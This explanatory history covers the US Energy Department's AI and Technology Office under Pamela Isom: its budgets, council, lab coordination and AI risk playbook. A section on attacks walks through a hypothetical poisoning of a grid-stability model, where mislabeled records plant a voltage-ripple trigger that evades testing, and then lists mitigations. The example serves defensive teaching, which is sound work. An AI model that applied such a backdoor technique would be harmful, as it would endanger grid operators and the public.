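# Pamela Isom and the US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, 2021–2022

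## What was the AI and Technology Office, and how did Isom come to lead it?

Pamela Isom ran the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) of the US Department of Energy (DOE) from April 2021 to 9 September 2022, at first as acting director. The office's job was to coordinate work on artificial intelligence across a department that does most of its research in 17 national laboratories. During Isom's tenure, DOE set up an AI Advancement Council of senior officials, and AITO developed a catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Management Playbook. The department first published a list of its AI uses in 2022. Isom had a handful of staff and a budget that Congress cut by more than half. She also inherited a presidential order on trustworthy AI from the previous administration.

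### The department and its laboratories

Most of DOE's money goes to things other than energy supply. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2022) describes its mission as addressing the country's climate, energy, environmental and nuclear security challenges through science and technology. The department's *Comparative Organization Summary* lists $44.3 billion in funding for fiscal year 2022, which ended on 30 September 2022, three weeks after Isom left. Of that, $20.4 billion went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. Another $8.5 billion paid for cleaning up contaminated sites, and $7.5 billion went to the Office of Science, which funds physics, chemistry, computing and other basic research.

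Much of the research happens in the national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. Usually, the government owns the site and equipment, while a company, university or nonprofit manages the lab under contract and employs its staff. Battelle, a nonprofit, operates Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for DOE in this way, as ExecutiveGov noted. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE operates itself.

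Headquarters steers a contractor-run laboratory mainly through its contract and its funding. A departmental directive generally binds the contractor only once a contracting officer has added it to the contract. Research money comes through program offices, such as the Office of Science or the Office of Nuclear Energy, which choose and fund their own projects. AITO managed no laboratory's contract and had no research program to fund. The three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) are also covered by the 1999 act that created the NNSA. Under that act, the agency's employees and contractors take direction from the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA administrator, and from no other DOE official outside the agency. The director of a small headquarters office like AITO could ask a laboratory what AI it was building, offer it advice or training, and bring its people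 into a working group, but needed the Secretary, the NNSA administrator or a program office to compel it to do anything.

### A coordinating hub

Rick Perry, Secretary of Energy under President Trump, created AITO on 5 September 2019 and announced it the next day. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) presented it as a "coordinating hub" for the department's AI work and a response to the president's call for a national AI strategy. DOE's laboratories housed four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, with three faster machines under construction, and already applied AI to materials science, the electric grid, cybersecurity and medicine. Headquarters already had an AI post. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fueled AI is Transforming Health Research* (2019), a newsletter from the same month, mentions a Deputy Under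 Secretary for Artificial Intelligence.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers included the office's first mission statement in *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*. AITO was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, scale up AI development throughout the department, and "synchronize AI activities" so that they served DOE's core missions, widened its partnerships and supported American leadership. It would report to Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science. By December 2020 the office had added a vision that DOE should become the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI, which the department posted in *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*.

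Both statements are about going faster, and neither mentions risk. The office's first full budget request has a line about AI reflecting "responsible and ethical norms", but the subject was far from central in its early papers. The later playbook therefore expanded what the office did.

Cheryl Ingstad was the first director. Dabbar swore her in on 4 February 2020, five months after the office's creation, according to the Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020). She came from the manufacturer 3M, where she had worked on turning AI research into products. She had earlier been an intelligence officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

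On paper, Ingstad's office had more authority than the one Isom later described to Congress. The Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020), sent to Congress the month Ingstad took office, made AITO the lead for "coordinating and overseeing" DOE's AI efforts. Program offices and laboratories were to bring their funded AI projects to AITO for oversight, and a database called the AI Exchange would help them copy what worked and avoid paying for the same thing twice.

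Two years later, under Isom, the wording was more modest. The Department of Energy's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) describes AITO as the "principal organizer" of AI work that cuts across the department. AITO analyzes the program offices' portfolios of AI projects, looks for gaps and "recommends" programs to fill them. The change of verb may not mean much, since a new administration had come in between the two documents and budget prose is not a legal grant of power. Still, the office had no laboratory contracts or research money, so "recommends" is the more accurate description of what it could do.

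### Money and staff

AITO began with $2.5 million and seven staff in fiscal 2020. The department then asked for an increase to $4.9 million and 12 staff, and for a separate appropriation for the office. Congress agreed to neither request, keeping the budget at $2.5 million and leaving AITO in the general administration account, which also funded the lawyers, the press office and the personnel department.

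The Biden administration's first budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by 40 percent for fiscal 2022, to $1.5 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Discretionary Detail by Appropriation* (2021). Congress enacted a deeper cut, recorded in the department's *FY 2024 Congressional Justification* (2023).

| Fiscal year | DOE requested | Congress enacted | Staff in DOE's budget tables |
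|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.9 million | $2.5 million | 4 (12 requested) |
| 2022 | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | 4 |
| 2023 | $2.6 million | $1.0 million | 4 (requested) |
| 2024 | nothing | not applicable here | none requested |

The 2022 staff figure is uncertain. DOE drew up that table while the government was running on stopgap funding, which would have given AITO $2.5 million for the year. The table listed $2.0 million for four people's salaries and benefits. (DOE did not explain why the same sum had covered seven people in 2020.) Congress enacted only $1.0 million, half the amount listed for salaries and benefits, so either the office had fewer than four people on its own payroll for part of the year, or it used leftover funds or other offices' money. The published budgets don't show which.

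AITO's 2022 appropriation was about one dollar in every 44,000 of the whole department's funding. All of the office's money was for what DOE calls program direction, which covers pay, travel, contractors and overheads. For fiscal 2023 the department planned to cut the office's travel budget from $100,000 to $10,000, which would have to cover laboratory visits, conferences and international meetings. It also planned to spend more on contractors, who would support the new AI Advancement Council, among other things.

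### Isom's path to the office

Isom managed government computer systems before she came to AITO. Before entering federal service, she was a technology architect at IBM and a cloud strategy leader at Dell Technologies, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Her official Department of Energy biography also lists work as a software engineer and consultant, a book, several patents, a master's degree in information systems management from Walden University and a bachelor's in business administration from Chaminade University of Honolulu.

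In 2015 Isom joined the US Patent and Trademark Office, where she directed the office that designed and built its patent, trademark and corporate systems. She moved to DOE in July 2018 as a deputy chief information officer responsible for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation. The chief information officer's organization, part of DOE headquarters, runs the department's networks and cybersecurity. It had 124 federal staff and $140 million in fiscal 2021, so Isom's move to AITO took her from one of the larger administrative offices to one of the smallest.

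Isom became acting director in April 2021, and DOE announced her as director on 2 August. The department's notice, *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021), credits her with beginning to define a vision for the office based on better strategic coordination and partnerships, in areas from national security to climate resilience and energy justice. A written program plan followed in September.

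Her background was a fairly good fit for the work that followed. A chief information officer's organization ordinarily tracks a portfolio of systems, sets controls and keeps an inventory, and Executive Order 13960 called for much the same work on AI. Her official biography gives no indication of whether laboratory scientists valued that experience.

Isom stepped down on 9 September 2022, a DOE spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk. The department had not announced a successor when MeriTalk reported her departure.

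### Executive Order 13960

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, on 3 December 2020, four months before Isom took over at AITO. It rests on the idea that agencies will get the benefit of AI only if the public trusts how they use it. It commits them to nine principles whenever they design, develop, acquire or use AI. In plain words:

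1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values: the use complies with the Constitution and the law, including the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: the benefits significantly outweigh the risks, and the agency is able to assess and manage those risks.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective: the agency applies a system to the kind of task its training prepared it for, and the system does that task well.
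4. Safe, secure and resilient: the system can withstand its own weaknesses as well as deliberate manipulation and attack.
5. Understandable: experts, users and others who need to can make adequate sense of how the system works and what comes out of it.
6. Responsible and traceable: it is clear which people answer for what, and the agency keeps records of the system's design, use, and relevant inputs and outputs.
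7. Regularly monitored: the agency keeps testing its systems against the principles and has a way to override or shut down one that goes wrong.
8. Transparent: the agency tells Congress, the public and others concerned about its use of AI, within the limits of privacy and security.
9. Accountable: the agency enforces safeguards, audits whether people follow them, and trains the staff responsible.

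The order sets standards of conduct, but it gives no error rate above which a system counts as inaccurate and no test for whether an explanation is good enough. Several of the duties apply only "as appropriate" or as far as practicable. An agency applying the principles to a particular system had to work out the details, and something like AITO's playbook could help with that.

The order covers AI that agencies use to carry out their missions, improve their decisions or provide a benefit to the public. It applies to both old and new systems, AI embedded in larger systems, and AI that outside parties develop for an agency. Using a contractor therefore does not in itself exempt a system, which matters at the Department of Energy because contractors run nearly all of its laboratories. The order excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems in other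 departments, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

Research and development is also outside its scope, although the principles should inform research aimed at future government use. This exclusion is minor for most agencies but very large for DOE, whose laboratories exist to do research. The national security exclusion also removes part of the NNSA's work. The boundary between research and operations is hard to draw in practice. A model that a physicist trains to sort particle collisions looks like research, and a model that schedules maintenance on the same laboratory's cooling plant looks like a use of AI in operations. The department has to decide cases that could go either way, such as a model that tunes the particle accelerator while an experiment is running.

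That decision directly affects the order's most concrete demand, an inventory of each agency's AI use cases, meaning specific applications of AI to a task. The federal Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' technology chiefs, had 60 days to write guidance on what to list and in what format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare its first inventory and had to prepare another every year. The inventory covers current and planned uses but excludes classified and sensitive ones.

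Agencies also had to check whether the AI they already used complied with the order. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, they had to draw up plans to fix or retire any system that did not comply, and they had to publish the inventory as far as practicable. At DOE, AITO took on the required tracking of AI projects. The department cited the order in its fiscal 2023 budget request as a reason for the office's portfolio work, but misnumbered it as 13970.

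## How did Isom try to coordinate AI across the department and its laboratories?

Isom wanted AITO to do more than track projects for the presidential order. On 6 July 2021 she signed a plan for the office, the Department of Energy's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021). Her staff revised it at the end of August, after comments from DOE's program offices and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI policy from the White House. The plan ran from July 2021 to September 2022, almost exactly the rest of her time in the job.

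### The 2021 plan

The plan had five goals. The first was responsible and trustworthy AI, for which AITO would publish the risk playbook, write guidelines for protecting conversational AI (such as chatbots) from attack, run challenges with other agencies, and improve the AI Exchange, the department's database of AI projects. The second goal was an AI strategy for the whole department, and the third was a council whose members could make decisions for their program offices. The other two were partnerships, at home and abroad, and training.

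The strategy had six questions to answer. In plainer words:

- How could DOE better apply its AI investments to its missions and policies, including equity, energy justice, climate resilience and cybersecurity?
- How should it arrange those investments to have the most effect?
- How could AI strengthen the department's cyber defenses?
- Was DOE planning to use AI on hard problems, especially those with no data sets, in areas such as explosives and nuclear work?
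- What was coming next in AI, and where did current investments fall short of what the missions needed?
- How could DOE work better with others and help lead internationally?

The fourth question is the most specific to DOE. Machine learning usually needs many examples, and there have been few nuclear accidents to learn from. The questions about investments are more basic, but answering them required knowing what the department was already spending on AI. The first step toward the strategy was an inventory of current and planned AI assets and investments, which suggests that nobody had a complete account in 2021. After the inventory, AITO would choose priorities and draw up a roadmap with pilot projects.

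The AI Exchange, begun before Isom arrived, was the tool for that first step. Her plan listed improvements to it first among the office's achievements for fiscal 2021. The department's fiscal 2023 budget request describes what is apparently the same system without using the name. AITO's reviews covered projects and planned investments on both classified and unclassified networks. The office wanted to add machine learning to identify trends and knowledge graphs to record connections, such as which laboratory holds a data set and which projects use it.

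The database's quality depended on the entries that program offices and laboratories supplied, and AITO had no power of its own to require laboratories to submit them. The office was also short of money for the upgrades. It asked for $390,000 to pay contractors for all its work in fiscal 2023, but Congress granted well under half of its total request.

### What became of the goals

The coordination effort fell short most clearly on the departmental AI strategy. Isom listed developing it among her priorities in The Business of Government's *Insights from Pamela Isom* (2022), an interview dated 12 April. The budget request from the same spring describes AITO as leading the strategy's development in one paragraph and planning to "refine" it in another, so a draft may have existed. DOE does not appear to have published a departmental AI strategy before Isom left that September. It eventually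 published one in 2025.

AITO made more progress on the goal of trustworthy AI. It produced the playbook and, by the time of the interview, had formed a Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force. The guidelines on conversational AI are harder to trace. Isom's plan lists a risk analysis of conversational AI among the fiscal 2021 work, but the later budget request mentions the subject only as a topic for student researchers, with DOE's loan office as one possible user.

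AITO had many partnerships, at least on paper. By 2021 it had a framework for international partnerships and had begun work under it with India, the Netherlands and two US science agencies. It also listed among its achievements a wildfire prediction system built with a consortium called First Five. The office sat on several interagency groups, including one on AI and equity and another on the mental health of soldiers and veterans.

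The most concrete partnership came in May 2022, when AITO joined the Frontier Development Lab, a research program whose partners include NASA, Google Cloud and Nvidia. The program puts machine learning specialists in teams with scientists from other fields. According to the SETI Institute's *US Department of Energy Joins Frontier Development Lab* (2022), AITO's role was to apply this approach to clean energy, Earth science and climate resilience. DOE's spring budget request already refers to the "success" of a Frontier Development Lab challenge led by AITO, so either the work began well before the announcement or the department claimed success too early.

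Training suited a small office because AITO could offer courses without anyone's permission. It ran AI training for executives in 2021 and then courses for leaders and practitioners, which the budget request describes as popular. For fiscal 2023 it planned to take on at least five student researchers, a large group for an office with four staff, though a small one for a department with 17 laboratories.

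Isom told The Business of Government that she had divided those staff into two teams, each led by a program manager. One analyzed the department's AI portfolio, and the other worked on the strategy, partnerships and the council. If both managers were federal employees, they and Isom made up three of the four people in DOE's budget tables.

### The AI Advancement Council

Isom's plan called for a council that represented every part of DOE with a stake in AI. Its members would be "AI translators" between business and technical staff, and would pass knowledge between offices that otherwise had little reason to talk. What DOE set up in April 2022 was smaller and more senior. David Turk, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, approved the charter of the AI Advancement Council, according to OpenGov Asia, which listed five seats:

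- the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation, as co-chair
- the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who is also the NNSA administrator, as co-chair
- the director of AITO, as executive secretariat
- the General Counsel
- the director of the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence

The choice of co-chairs partly solved AITO's main problem, its lack of authority over the laboratories. The NNSA administrator can direct the three weapons laboratories. The Office of Science, which oversees ten of the other fourteen, answered to the Under Secretary for Science and Innovation. If the co-chairs agreed that the laboratories should report their AI projects, or test them in a certain way, most of the laboratories would have had to take the request seriously. The membership was narrower as a result. DOE's third under secretary, responsible for infrastructure, was not a member. Neither was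 the chief information officer, whose organization Isom had come from, nor anyone from a laboratory.

The council's job was to coordinate DOE's AI activities, set priorities, and advise AITO on the strategy and how to carry it out. AITO ran the council's operations. The Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force sat below the council, and the program offices and laboratories did have representatives on it. The task force was drawing up principles and practices for the department, including ways of checking that AI systems work as intended. The department also planned more task forces to help carry out the strategy, according to the budget request.

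Some coverage of Isom's departure described the council differently. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported on 15 September 2022 that Isom had led it, and there were also reports that it held "other" federal agencies to account. The second claim is almost certainly wrong. All five seats belonged to DOE officials, the council's work concerned DOE's own AI, and a deputy secretary of energy can't give a committee power over other agencies.

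Isom probably did more than anyone else to create the council, though she did not chair it. DOE's budget request and OpenGov Asia agree on who did. The request calls AITO the council's "founding member and architect", and the council was in her plan nine months before it had a charter. She had little time to use it. FedScoop reported on 29 April that the first meeting would be in June, which left little more than three months before she stepped down.

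### Working with the laboratories

The largest joint exercise of Isom's tenure was AI@DOE, a series of roundtable workshops from December 2021 to February 2022. Their purpose was to identify what AI research the department would need over the next decade. Grout, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report*, set out four priorities:

- AI to advance scientific discovery and new technology
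- AI to support high-consequence decisions while managing the risk
- AI to help DOE respond to national and global issues
- AI to help look after the environment and critical infrastructure

These four are so broad that almost any DOE project would probably fit at least one. The second is the most interesting for Isom's purposes because it treats risk as part of the research problem. A model that advises a power grid operator is of little use if nobody can tell when to distrust it, and finding that out takes research as well as paperwork.

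Four laboratory scientists wrote the report: Ray Grout of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Kelly Rose of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, Valerie Taylor of Argonne and Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore. They wrote it for the Office of Science, the NNSA and the applied energy offices, which had the research money. The Department of Energy's catalogue of technical reports lists the work as done "in collaboration with" AITO, but how much AITO contributed is unclear. Isom's plan mentions listening sessions and workshop planning for the departmental strategy, and the roundtables may have grown out of those. One catalogue dates the report 16 November 2022, two months after Isom left.

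The laboratories organized another series of AI workshops in 2022, under the guidance of the Office of Science and the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023) compiles the results. Researchers from different laboratories evidently didn't need a coordinating office to meet and plan the scientific side of AI.

Isom also visited the laboratories in person, including Lawrence Livermore on 2 March 2022. The Department of Energy's *AITO Director Pamela Isom Visits Lawrence Livermore Laboratory* (2022) lists a tour of the National Ignition Facility, where physicists use lasers to study nuclear fusion, along with briefings on supercomputing and a discussion of climate and energy with laboratory scientists. The notice mentions no agreement, joint project or review of the laboratory's AI. Isom seems to have gone to learn what Livermore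 was doing, a sensible first step toward coordination.

### The coordinating role after Isom

AITO did not keep the role for long. DOE requested no money for the office for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the department to set up a new office, and DOE launched the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies on 12 December. Dabbs (2023) reported in *DOE launches AI office* that it would lead work on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. Its director, Helena Fu, also became the department's chief AI officer, a title Isom had never held.

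The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (SEAB), a panel of outside experts, recommended something similar in *Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Department of Energy* (2024), presented that July. The board advised DOE to consider creating an internal AI organization, "perhaps a small team", that would coordinate across the department and act as its point of contact for other agencies and the laboratories. This is close to a description of AITO, which the memo does not mention. The memo also does not mention Fu's office, perhaps because the board drafted the text earlier, when a report due in April 2024 was still to come. The board's conditions for success included sufficient resources, which AITO under Isom clearly lacked, as well as a team with technical expertise equal to the best outside and the Secretary's direct involvement.

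Isom's council outlasted her by at least three years, in a changed form. The Department of Energy's *CIO Governance Board Membership List* (2025), dated September, still includes the AI Advancement Council, but with the Deputy Secretary as chair, the chief AI officer as vice-chair and the chief information officer as a member. A month later, the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an AI Governance Board with the same job and the same two leaders, which looks like the council under a new name. The director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies served as the board's secretariat, as Isom had for the council.

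The board has stricter rules on laboratory participation. Every member must be a federal employee, which excludes the staff of contractor-run laboratories. The chair can invite laboratory staff to give individual advice, but they can't take part in decisions, and the board must avoid having the same outsiders attend regularly. The board has to meet only once a year. A working group below it handles routine coordination between program offices.

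DOE finally had a public AI strategy with the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated October 2025. It answers some of the questions in Isom's plan, such as how each mission uses AI, although "energy dominance" has replaced equity and climate resilience as a theme. DOE had less to report on investments. Transparent tracking of AI spending, the purpose of the AI Exchange, is still a goal, and DOE concedes that it has "persistent data silos" and uneven adoption of AI. The strategy's list of DOE offices active in AI does not include AITO.

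The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies seems to have lost its role quickly as well. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy approved on 29 December 2025, gives the chief AI officer support from a new Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and from the chief information officer's staff. The AI Governance Board keeps its coordinating role. The policy exempts most basic and applied research, and therefore much of the laboratories' use of generative AI.

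The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* uses AITO's name but describes a very different mission. A planned Scientific Superintelligence Lab would gather data from all 17 laboratories, train AI models on it and explore building laboratories that run their own experiments. The office's team of four comes mainly from technology companies. The page is undated and its contact section is still headed "The Office of Placeholder", so it is weak evidence that the office is operating.

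Much of DOE's current AI effort goes into the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI that President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House science office coordinates it, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which sets out the program's 26 scientific and technical challenges. The think tank IFP has argued that DOE needs to define the program's goals more clearly before Congress gives it more money.

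## What did the office mean by trustworthy AI, and how did its risk playbook work?

Officially, trustworthy AI at AITO meant AI that met the nine principles of Executive Order 13960. Users of the office's playbook could sort risks by those principles. Isom also used the term to cover ethics and fairness, including who benefits from energy technology.

### Isom's view of trustworthy AI

The office's mission statement gradually came to include trustworthiness. The December 2020 version was about delivering AI faster and did not mention trust. The program plan that Isom signed for the Department of Energy in July 2021 kept the emphasis on speed but added advice on "trustworthy AI/ML strategies". Desmond (2021), in *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI*, reported on a talk Isom gave that October and described the office as speeding up the development and adoption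 of AI, with no qualifier such as "trustworthy". By April 2022, when The Business of Government interviewed Isom, the mission was to speed up the adoption of "responsible and trustworthy AI", and she said she liked to emphasize those words.

Isom based her ethical argument on AI's lack of self-awareness. She argued that a system can tell right from wrong only if its data carry those labels, so its only moral compass comes from its developers, the other specialists who work with them, and the data. This fits supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the correct answer. It fits less well with large language models, which became common after Isom left and pick up moral language from ordinary text. Her conclusion, that the people who build a system must answer for what it does, holds in both cases.

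Isom said responsible and trustworthy AI had her personal attention because she had "a passion for equity". She wanted AI to make access to energy fairer and feared that it could widen existing gaps. If a utility trained a model on smart-meter readings to decide which power lines to upgrade first, neighborhoods with few smart meters would hardly appear in the data, and the model could rank their needs too low without anyone intending it. In the October 2021 talk, Isom had warned more generally that an organization can have "tons and tons of data" that still isn't representative.

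Her main remedy was to have a diverse group of people check the system's results or take part from the start. She called this having a "human in the loop" and considered it one of the best ways to prevent bias. The phrase more often means a person who approves or overrides a system's individual decisions. Diverse reviewers may well notice that a data set leaves out a community, but they are less likely to notice that a model makes slightly more errors for one group than another, because someone has to measure the errors over many cases to find the difference.

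Isom also wanted independent verification and validation, in which people who did not build a system check that it meets its specification and works for its purpose. In April 2022 this was still a plan, and the department's trustworthy AI task force was going to look at how to set up the teams. She wanted tools to audit and certify AI systems as well. She returned most often to monitoring, saying that staff should "stay close to the models" after release and keep comparing their performance with what the department had intended.

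### Attacks on AI systems

Isom's second reason for monitoring a model was that someone might attack it. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness*, a set of slides that AITO posted on 12 October 2021, defines adversarial AI as malicious techniques "designed to deceive, degrade, or invert" machine-learning models. Inverting a model means using its outputs to work out private information about its training data.

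The slides distinguish these attacks from conventional hacking, which usually exploits a mistake in code. An adversarial attack can succeed even when the code has no mistakes, because it exploits the way a model learns from data. Some attacks corrupt the training, for example by poisoning the data. Others feed the trained model inputs that fool it or make it reveal information. Both kinds can work on images, sound, text and radar-like sensor readings, and AITO listed hostile states, terrorists, criminals and hobbyists as possible attackers.

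A damaged model may keep running normally. In a webinar on 9 March 2022, which MeriTalk covered, Isom said attackers can distort models from their original intent and "we may not even know". She also thought the government used AI too little in its own defense. In October 2021, MeriTalk quoted her as saying that adversaries used AI for cybersecurity more than "we" did, and that AI could detect suspicious activity that human teams often miss.

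### Looking up a risk

Desmond credited the playbook to Isom, while the slides credit AITO as a whole. In October 2021 the playbook listed more than 100 risks, each with suggested mitigations, and AITO designed it so that staff could add more.

Users first narrowed the list with a keyword search or with filters that included the stage of the AI lifecycle, the type of risk, the assets involved, their role in the project and the nine principles. They then read the remaining entries and chose among the mitigations. In her October talk, Isom gave the example of a team that wants 90 percent accuracy but whose model reaches only 80. The playbook would help the team look at what might have gone wrong and what to consider in the design. It also covered AI on "edge" devices such as drones and phones, which process data where they collect it, and referred users to the relevant executive orders, including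 President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity.

The lifecycle filter reflects how AITO thought about security. The October slides divide the life of an AI system into five stages, with questions for each:

| Stage | Aim | Questions, in plainer words |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Secure the hardware and software | Who made the processors? Where does the firmware come from? Could someone have compromised the equipment? |
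| Data acquisition | Establish a chain of custody for the data | Did we buy the data set? Who compiled and labeled it? Has anyone cleaned and encrypted it? |
| Model development | Secure training and testing | Who trained the model? Could someone subvert the training? Where did the test data come from? |
| Deployment | Integrate the system securely | Have we identified and protected the systems in use? Are we watching them for anomalies? |
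| Predictions | Monitor the output | Are the outputs accurate, reliable and unbiased? Who has access? Could an attacker learn something by probing them? |

Most of these questions are about where something came from and who could have had access to it. A chief information officer's staff would approach any important system this way. Asking the questions takes little knowledge of machine learning, but answering them can be much harder. For example, a laboratory that downloads a free model from the internet may be unable to find out who labeled the training data.

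Only one of the 14 questions mentions bias. But AITO made the slides to raise awareness of cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to how much the playbook covered fairness.

### An example: a poisoned grid model

The following example, which is not from the playbook, uses training data for a power-grid model to show how the stages fit together. The setting comes from Oygenblik's research proposal *Enabling Live Behavioral Monitoring of Mission-Critical AI Systems*, which describes a hypothetical attack on a model at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The model uses live sensor data to predict when the grid will become unstable.

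Suppose a model learns from 100,000 archived sensor records, each labeled "stable" or "unstable". An attacker with access to the archive adds 500 records of real instability, after inserting a faint voltage ripple at one substation into each and changing its label to "stable". The model learns to associate the ripple with stability. Its developers then test it on clean records, where the ripple never occurs, and its accuracy looks normal. Testing it on records from the same archive wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the false labels would count the model's mistakes as correct answers. Months later the attacker produces the ripple while disturbing the grid, and the model raises no alarm.

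This case is harder than Isom's model with 80 percent accuracy because the developers see no shortfall, so they would have to consult the playbook before anything seemed wrong. A developer might filter the playbook by the data acquisition stage and the principle "safe, secure and resilient", or search for "poisoning". Sensible mitigations would be to record everyone who handles the archive, check the files for unexplained changes, and compare the labels with an independent log of grid disturbances. At the model development stage, the team could keep a test set that nobody with access to the archive can edit. Monitoring after release would help least, since the model performs well until the ripple appears.

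### What the 138 risks covered

By the time of its public release the playbook had grown to 138 risks. Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook* counted them by what the playbook calls their "primary principle":

| Principle | Risks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 | 33% |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 | 18% |
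| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 | 11% |
| Accountable | 14 | 10% |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 | 8% |
| Regularly monitored | 8 | 6% |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 | 6% |
| Understandable | 6 | 4% |
| Transparent | 5 | 4% |

The first two principles account for 51 percent of the risks, and the last two for 8 percent. Stanford Law School cautioned that principles with fewer entries are not necessarily less important, but concluded that the count shows how DOE thinks about AI risk. It suggested that lawyers could use the count to decide which risks to analyze first in AI contracts.

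That conclusion is too strong. The count shows where the playbook lists the most separate risks, but it doesn't measure how likely or harmful each risk is, and it depends on how finely the playbook divides them. A model can be inaccurate in many technical ways, and each can be its own entry. A lawyer who ranked risks by these counts would put transparency last, even though a single entry, "Nobody can explain this decision," could apply to half the department's systems.

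The count also can't show whether the playbook reflected Isom's concern with equity, which she called a passion. None of the nine principles is called equity or fairness. The closest is the lawful principle, which includes civil rights and has 15 risks, only about 11 percent of the playbook. But each risk has only one primary principle, and a risk about bias could be listed under accuracy, since a data set that leaves out poor neighborhoods also makes a model less accurate. AITO's own slides put "accurate, reliable and unbiased" together in one question. Some of the 46 accuracy risks may therefore be about bias, but finding out how many would require reading the individual entries.

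### Release, and the link with NIST

DOE staff could use the playbook by October 2021. The program plan had already listed it among the office's achievements for fiscal 2021, with publication for other agencies as the next step. Isom said in October that her office would share it with other agencies "soon", and the White House science office was helping to prepare an external version. In March 2022 she gave a later date, fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022.

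AITO published the playbook early. *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (Cooper, 2022) gives the publication date as 15 August 2022. Isom said her office was already planning the next release and would hold town halls to collect comments, but she left less than four weeks later.

One of AITO's main partners was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and was writing its own AI Risk Management Framework. Isom said in March 2022 that NIST would be "integrating aspects of the playbook" into that work. In August, Cooper quoted her as saying that AITO meant its playbook to complement existing frameworks rather than replace them.

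NIST published a second draft of its framework on 18 August, three days after DOE released its playbook. GovWin IQ's *NIST Issues Second Draft of the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) noted that the draft came with a first version of NIST's own playbook. NIST completed the framework on 26 January 2023.

NIST's playbook is organized by the outcomes an organization should achieve, while DOE's is organized by risk. NIST's framework groups these outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The playbook suggests actions for reaching them, which NIST describes as voluntary and as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. An organization using NIST's playbook for the grid model might start by asking whether it has a policy on data from outside suppliers, while a developer using DOE's could look up data poisoning directly. An agency could reasonably have used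 both, with NIST's suited to the people running its AI program and DOE's to someone with a specific concern about a particular system.

It is unclear how much NIST took from DOE. NIST credits its playbook to collaboration with "the private and public sectors", which could include AITO and many others. GovExec's *Inside the Department of Energy's AI Risk Management Playbook* (2022), an advertisement for a podcast, says DOE released its own playbook "alongside" NIST. This probably overstates NIST's role, since Isom described NIST as a partner in developing a playbook that AITO released.

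### Did anyone use it?

There is better evidence that people knew about the playbook than that they used it. In the December 2022 GovExec podcast, a specialist from NetApp, one of the podcast's two sponsors, discussed how agencies could apply the playbook's strategies. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), a study of how federal agencies responded to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, cites the playbook, as does *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), which offers a tool for assessing AI risks. None of this shows that a project team looked up a risk in the playbook and changed its system as a result. DOE does not appear to have published any such case, or any figures on how many people used the playbook.

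It is also unclear what became of the promised second edition. Soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, GovCIO Media's *Energy Leaders Eye Next Phase of AI* reported that DOE would soon release its "second playbook". The article's source was Gardy Rosius, an associate deputy chief information officer whose portfolio closely matched the one Isom had held before AITO. Rosius said an updated version would include ideas from the order.

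Rosius may have meant a different document. The article calls the first version a playbook of "AI guidelines", and DOE was also producing a reference guide to generative AI in this period. That guide did get further editions, and DOE's October 2025 compliance plan says a third version is coming. No second edition of the AI Risk Management Playbook seems to have appeared.

The same compliance plan does not mention AITO's playbook. It uses NIST's risk guidance, including NIST's playbook, and adds a way to stop a project, which AITO never had. A working group has written a checklist for identifying "high-impact" AI. The owner of a high-impact system must follow minimum risk practices, and if they cannot, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use. The process still depends heavily on owners reporting their own systems, but it gives developers a stronger reason to deal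 with risks than a catalogue of suggestions could.

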